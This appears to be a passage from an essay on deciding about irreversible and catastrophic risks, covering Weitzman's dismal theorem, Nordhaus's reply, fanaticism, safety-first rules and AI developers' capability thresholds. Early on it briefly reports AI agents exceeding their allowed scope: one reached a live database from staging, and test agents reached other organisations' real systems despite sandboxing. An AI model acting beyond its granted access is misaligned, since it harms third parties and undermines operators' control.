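Under the rules, each organisation decides what counts as high or low reversibility. It could label an error "reversible" whether restoration works half the time or 99% of the time, but in the opening example the expected loss is more than 30 times higher at the lower rate. His requirement that somebody has tested the restoration is therefore more useful than the label, especially if the organisation records how often the restoration worked.

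### Harms outside the reach of an undo

A rollback can restore only the systems it covers. PocketOS's agent started in a staging environment, but the token let it reach the live database. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached other organisations' real systems, despite test environments meant to limit what the agents could affect.

Even a small chance that an error affects somebody else's system can undo much of the benefit of restoration. Suppose one error in 1,000 does so and costs $1 million, which the firm's own backups can't reduce. This adds $10 to the expected loss per task in the opening example, as much as all the failed restorations together. It also raises the most that one error can cost from $100,000 to $1 million. A firm should therefore rely on a test environment to limit losses only if it has checked that the agent can't act outside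 it.

Some harms are permanent even when they start inside the environment. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, a rollback can restore the sender's mailbox but can't delete the stranger's copy. The firm can change a leaked password before anyone uses it, but has no similar remedy for a patient's leaked medical history.

Ang and colleagues accept that branching doesn't prevent leaks, so they propose separate controls on where information may go. These controls have to cover combinations of answers that look harmless individually. If an agent is allowed to report a department's travel spending both with and without one employee, a reader can subtract one total from the other to find what she spent.

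Researchers have tested such controls inside five database systems, with almost no loss of speed on standard queries. They also asked two language models whether queries broke a simple rule. The models scored only 0.4 on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Enforcing the same rules once data has left the database is still a research goal.

Physical harm often can't be undone. Ghanem limits his framework to software partly because physical systems often can't return to their earlier state. A warehouse robot can put a box back on the shelf, but it can't reverse a worker's broken arm, so its owner has to prevent such injuries by limiting its speed and force or keeping people out of its way.

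## Should expected value decide when the loss would be catastrophic?

A firm still has to decide whether to risk an error it can't undo. Suppose a firm with $10 million of capital must choose between two automated systems, Bold and Steady, for the coming year. Bold will earn $1.2 million unless it loses all the firm's capital and puts it out of business, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Steady will earn $1 million and can't ruin the firm. The risk of ruin lowers Bold's expected gain by only about $11, so its expected gain is still almost $200,000 higher than Steady's.

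Someone who refuses Bold may think that expected *money* misleads, because going out of business is worse than losing $10 million. That person can keep the method and count ruin as a larger loss. A more radical critic thinks that expected *utility* misleads too, because a weighted average gives the wrong answer even when each outcome is valued correctly. A third person accepts both averages but doesn't believe anyone knows that the chance is one in a million, or how bad ruin would be.

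### A large enough cost

Defenders of expected utility argue that a catastrophe needs no special rule as long as its full cost is included in the calculation. Bold earns $200,000 more than Steady, and ruin has a probability of 0.000001, so the break-even cost of ruin is $200,000/0.000001, or about $200 billion. Owners who would lose $10 million and their jobs should choose Bold. If the failure would also destroy a city, they should choose Steady, provided they count the city's losses too.

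Uncertainty about the probability of ruin doesn't by itself rule out using expected value. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that Bold's risk of ruin is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The average is still about one in a million, so this year's decision is the same. The firm can also calculate how much an inspection that revealed the true risk would be worth. If ruin would cost $100 billion, Bold's advantage over Steady is about $100,000 after subtracting the expected cost of ruin. With the inspection, the firm would choose Bold only if the risk was low, which would raise the average advantage over always choosing Steady to about $180,000. The firm should therefore pay up to about $80,000 for the inspection.

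This answer requires a definite utility for ruin, which some utility curves don't provide. Harriet, Samuelson's cautious investor, has a utility of −1/W, where W is her wealth. If she owned the firm and ruin left her with $1,000, she would choose Bold. If it left her with $100, she would choose Steady. The break-even amount is about $616, so a $10 million decision would, oddly, depend on a few hundred dollars left after bankruptcy. If ruin left her with nothing, her utility would be minus infinity and she would refuse Bold however small the risk.

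### When the sum has no limit

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of $1 million has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of $10 million 1 in 100, a loss of $100 million 1 in 1,000, and so on forever. Each possible loss adds $100,000 to the expected loss, so the sum grows without limit. If the probability fell by a factor of 20 at each step instead of 10, each contribution would be half the previous one and the sum would be $200,000. A distribution has a *fat tail* when probabilities fall slowly as losses grow.

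The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can happen in a standard analysis of climate change. He calls the result the *dismal theorem*. He considers how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries, after climate damage. Let y be the logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's, so that a very negative y means near-total collapse.

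If economists knew the average and spread of y, they could use a bell curve, which has a thin tail. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for every spread that fits the data turns the bell curve into a *Student's t* distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Under the bell curve, the chance of a fall of ten times the typical spread is less than 1 in 10²³. When the spread is estimated from only ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 1.3 million.

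The theorem then compares how fast the probability shrinks with how fast the harm grows. A person with constant relative risk aversion η values an extra unit of consumption at e^(−ηy), which becomes enormous as consumption approaches zero. The amount that people today should give up for one more certain unit in the future is

value of a future unit = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y and β is a discount for the delay. As y falls, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, but f(y) shrinks only like a power of the size of the fall. The exponential always wins eventually, so the integral is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough.

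Weitzman avoids the conclusion that people should sacrifice everything for the future by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which makes the value finite. He derives this floor from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's end. If η is 2 and civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth a million times as much. Nobody knows which figure is right, or whether either is close, and the policy may depend on it, which is the same problem Harriet had with her few hundred dollars.

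The theorem uses expected utility throughout, but it shows that data can't supply the inputs that matter most. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way around this is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. A firm has that knowledge if it lets an agent trade from an account holding $10,000, with no way to borrow. So an enforced limit on losses can reduce the expected loss and also put a ceiling on it, here $10,000, when nobody could otherwise calculate it.

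### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) examines those conditions, one of which is that the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines that people could pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. With the kind of utility curve that Weitzman uses, they should pay even if the chance of a hit is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate some tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive, so he prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

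For the expected loss to be infinite, the tail must also be very fat. Nordhaus looked at large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, each time the output left to a country halves, the outcome becomes eight times rarer. Nordhaus calculates that with this exponent, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the expected loss to be infinite, but Weitzman used 2. The estimated exponents ranged from about 2.3 for some of the most extreme falls to about 4.5, and even the lowest would require a risk aversion of about 3.3.

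These figures make an infinite sum less likely, but they come from national disasters while most of the world was still functioning. They include no worldwide collapse, and the theorem is about outcomes beyond the range of the data.

The two economists also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "unbelievably crude". He had started by averaging the upper limits from 22 studies. Nordhaus objected that this exaggerates the risk, because a small, imprecise study counts as much as a large one. In his example, averaging the upper limits of a study with 10 observations and one with 10,000 gives a figure more than 15 times as high as pooling their data. He also used evidence from ancient ice to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet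 by no more than about 12°C.

That is a good objection to the 20°C figure, but the calculation may still fail. Weitzman had already argued that even with a firm upper limit on temperature, we would still not know how much harm such temperatures would do. In a follow-up, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his approach.

Nordhaus's most useful point for other decisions is that the theorem does not include policy. An infinite expected loss matters to a choice only if the choice affects it. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they are no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad they would be. Likewise, a firm comparing Bold with Steady can ignore the chance that a war destroys it next year, because that chance is the same with both.

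He also suggests a practical test. A city that keeps buildings away from a geological fault could plan first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If the distance rises but levels off, the tail matters and the city can still find a best policy. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, no calculation will give a final answer. A firm can apply the same test by adding ever rarer and costlier failures to its estimate for Bold. It should stop trusting the estimate if its choice depends on how many of these failures it includes.

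### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Some critics reject expected utility even when every number is known. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. To maximise expected value, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Finite stakes can lead to the same choice. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

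Losses produce the same problem in reverse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a person negatively reckless if she would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. A firm that reasoned like this would have to give up a useful system whenever someone described a large enough disaster it might cause. If the firm replied that the chance was only 1 in 10³⁰, that person could describe a larger disaster.

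Most people find this absurd, but Beckstead and Thomas show that the alternatives are also hard to accept. They imagine a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day, and he dies that night.

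To avoid this result without being reckless, he has to be *timid*, which means refusing some swap that offers a vastly larger reward at a very slightly lower probability. If he isn't timid either, he has to give up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A timid person could say that value has an upper limit. Suppose a world with n good lives has a value of n/(n + 1 million), which never reaches 1. Starting from an empty world, a 90% chance of adding two good lives is then better than adding one for certain. But adding 10 million for certain is better than a 90% chance of adding 20 million, because the certain option has a value of 0.91 and the gamble has an expected value of 0.86. Wilkinson accepts this kind of reversal for dollars, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but not for lives, because each life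 should count as much as the last.

If a billion other good lives exist whatever anyone decides, the same formula now ranks the 90% chance of adding 20 million above adding 10 million for certain. The right choice therefore depends on people it doesn't affect, including those who lived thousands of years ago. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, because a donor would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

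Another way to be timid is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. But then an enormous benefit with a probability just below the cut-off counts for less than a trivial one with a probability just above it.

Intuition is also a poor guide to small probabilities. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is good evidence against trusting a feeling that some risk is too small to matter, though it doesn't show that people are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's answer to an objection from the philosopher Bradley Monton is weaker. Monton argues that a person lives only once and can't repeat a long shot until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so the gambles average out across all of them, but this doesn't hold if one failure would end everybody's decisions.

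*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post about the devil's tickets, instead treats decision theory as a tool that people can put aside when it leads to bad results, as they have done for most of history. That may be the most honest response to a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but the post doesn't specify how large the stakes must be before decision theory fails.

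The choice between Bold and Steady doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because engineers routinely deal with one-in-a-million probabilities and the firm's losses have a limit. Someone can reject fanaticism and still multiply a probability that small by the size of the loss. The dispute matters in practice when an advocate has no evidence for a tiny probability and relies on the size of the stake to make up for it.

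### Rules that treat ruin separately

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors proposed a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, nobody should take it, whatever its expected benefit, until its supporters show with near certainty that it is safe. The main reason is that repeated small risks of ruin add up. The rule leaves local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it doesn't forbid Bold if an error would ruin only the firm, but would forbid it if the same error could spread through the world's food supply.

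The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already raised the main objection to strong precautionary rules, which is that precaution carries risks too. Banning a new crop may prevent an ecological disaster but cause a famine. A rule against any action that might cause great harm can therefore forbid both the crop and the ban. Taleb and his co-authors partly avoid this problem by applying their rule only to global ruin, which excludes a famine in one region. The problem remains when both options could bring global ruin, as when the same research might cause a pandemic or prevent one. Someone then has to compare the two probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

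In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed a *safety-first* rule for investors. They set a minimum acceptable result and choose the investment with the lowest probability of falling below it. If returns follow a bell curve, this means choosing the highest value of

(average return − minimum) / standard deviation

That shortcut is dangerous for a system like Bold. Its standard deviation is only about $11,200, because it almost always earns exactly $1.2 million. If the lowest result the firm can accept is a loss of $5 million, the average is more than 550 standard deviations above that limit. A loss that large would be practically impossible under a bell curve, but its true chance is one in a million.

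Even with exact probabilities, Roy's rule ignores how far below the minimum the result falls. It ranks a one-in-two-million chance of losing $1 billion above a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5,000,001. The answer can also change with the minimum. Steady is safer if the firm only has to stay in business, but Bold is safer if it must earn at least $1.1 million to keep a promise to its investors, because Steady is certain to earn less than that.

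Under a *probability cap*, the decision-maker considers only options whose chance of ruin is below a fixed limit, then chooses the most profitable one. Like the safety-first rule, the cap doesn't account for how severe the loss would be, and capping the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk from many decisions.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate them. But a firm using it would choose Steady even if Steady earned only one dollar and Bold's chance of ruin was 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If Steady also had some tiny chance of ruining the firm, both options would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. Almost every real option could end in disaster, so the firm has to decide which disasters are too unlikely to count, and that requires probabilities.

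The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a less extreme theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, a cautious person can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. With two possible outcomes,

value = worst + r(q) × (best − worst)

where q is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) equals q, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use q², which turns a 50% chance of the better outcome into a weight of 25%.

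Squaring makes little difference to Bold. The probability of avoiding ruin is 0.999999, and its square is about 0.999998, so squaring doubles the weight of ruin and lowers the break-even cost from about $200 billion to $100 billion. To refuse Bold when ruin costs only $10 million, the firm would have to raise q to about the 18,000th power. It would then give a 99.9% chance of success a weight of less than one in 10 million, and would refuse almost every other risk. A function with a sharp drop just below certainty could single out tiny risks, but the firm would need a reason for putting the drop there.

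Buchak's theory also violates event-wise dominance, so the best choice can depend on whether a firm evaluates each decision separately or a whole year's decisions together, as in the dispute over Samuelson's colleague. Critics see this as a sign of irrationality, while defenders accept it as a consequence of caring about the overall spread of outcomes.

### Where the rules disagree

The table assumes that the probabilities are right and that ruin affects only the firm.

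| Rule | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | Bold | Steady earning within about $11 of Bold |
| Expected utility | Bold | Ruin as bad as losing more than about $200 billion |
| Precautionary rule for global ruin | No objection to Bold | Ruin that could spread worldwide |
| Safety-first, with survival as the minimum | Steady | A minimum profit of $1.1 million |
| Probability cap of 1 in 100,000 | Bold | A cap below one in a million |
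| Maximin | Steady | Any chance that Steady also ruins the firm, which would make them equal |
| Risk-weighted utility, with r(q) = q² | Bold | Ruin as bad as losing more than about $100 billion |

The expected-utility row assumes that the owner puts a finite cost on ruin, unlike Harriet if she were left with nothing.

Safety-first and maximin favor Steady because they give no weight to the extra $200,000 from Bold. They would still favor Steady if Bold earned $1 billion more with the same risk of ruin. Few firms would make that choice, and few people would want a firm to risk a city for $200,000 just because the probability was below a cap. Expected utility gives sensible answers in both cases if somebody can estimate the cost and probability to within about a factor of ten.

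If ruin would cost Bold's owners $10 million, the chance of it could be more than 10,000 times higher than they think and Bold would still have the higher expected gain, though at that point they might well want to allow for risk aversion. If a failure could cost $100 billion, a chance of two in a million instead of one would remove Bold's advantage. By the rule of three, a firm would need millions of independent, error-free trials to tell such rates apart, and its safety argument could also be flawed. In that situation, a strict limit on what the system can do may be easier to defend than an expected-value calculation.

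### Severity thresholds for AI

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly use such limits for catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It classifies a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without further protection could pose a risk of severe harm.

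Developers can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack much more easily than they can estimate the chance that somebody will use it to cause $200 billion of damage. A capability threshold therefore avoids the least reliable number in the calculation. But it has some of the safety-first rule's weaknesses. It puts a harm that kills 5,000 people in the same class as one that kills 5 million, and a model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

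The thresholds also require judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide when the safeguards have made severe harm unlikely enough. But they stop a developer from justifying a release simply by pointing to its profits. Under expected value alone, an extra $200,000 in profit would justify a one-in-a-million chance of causing $200 billion of damage.
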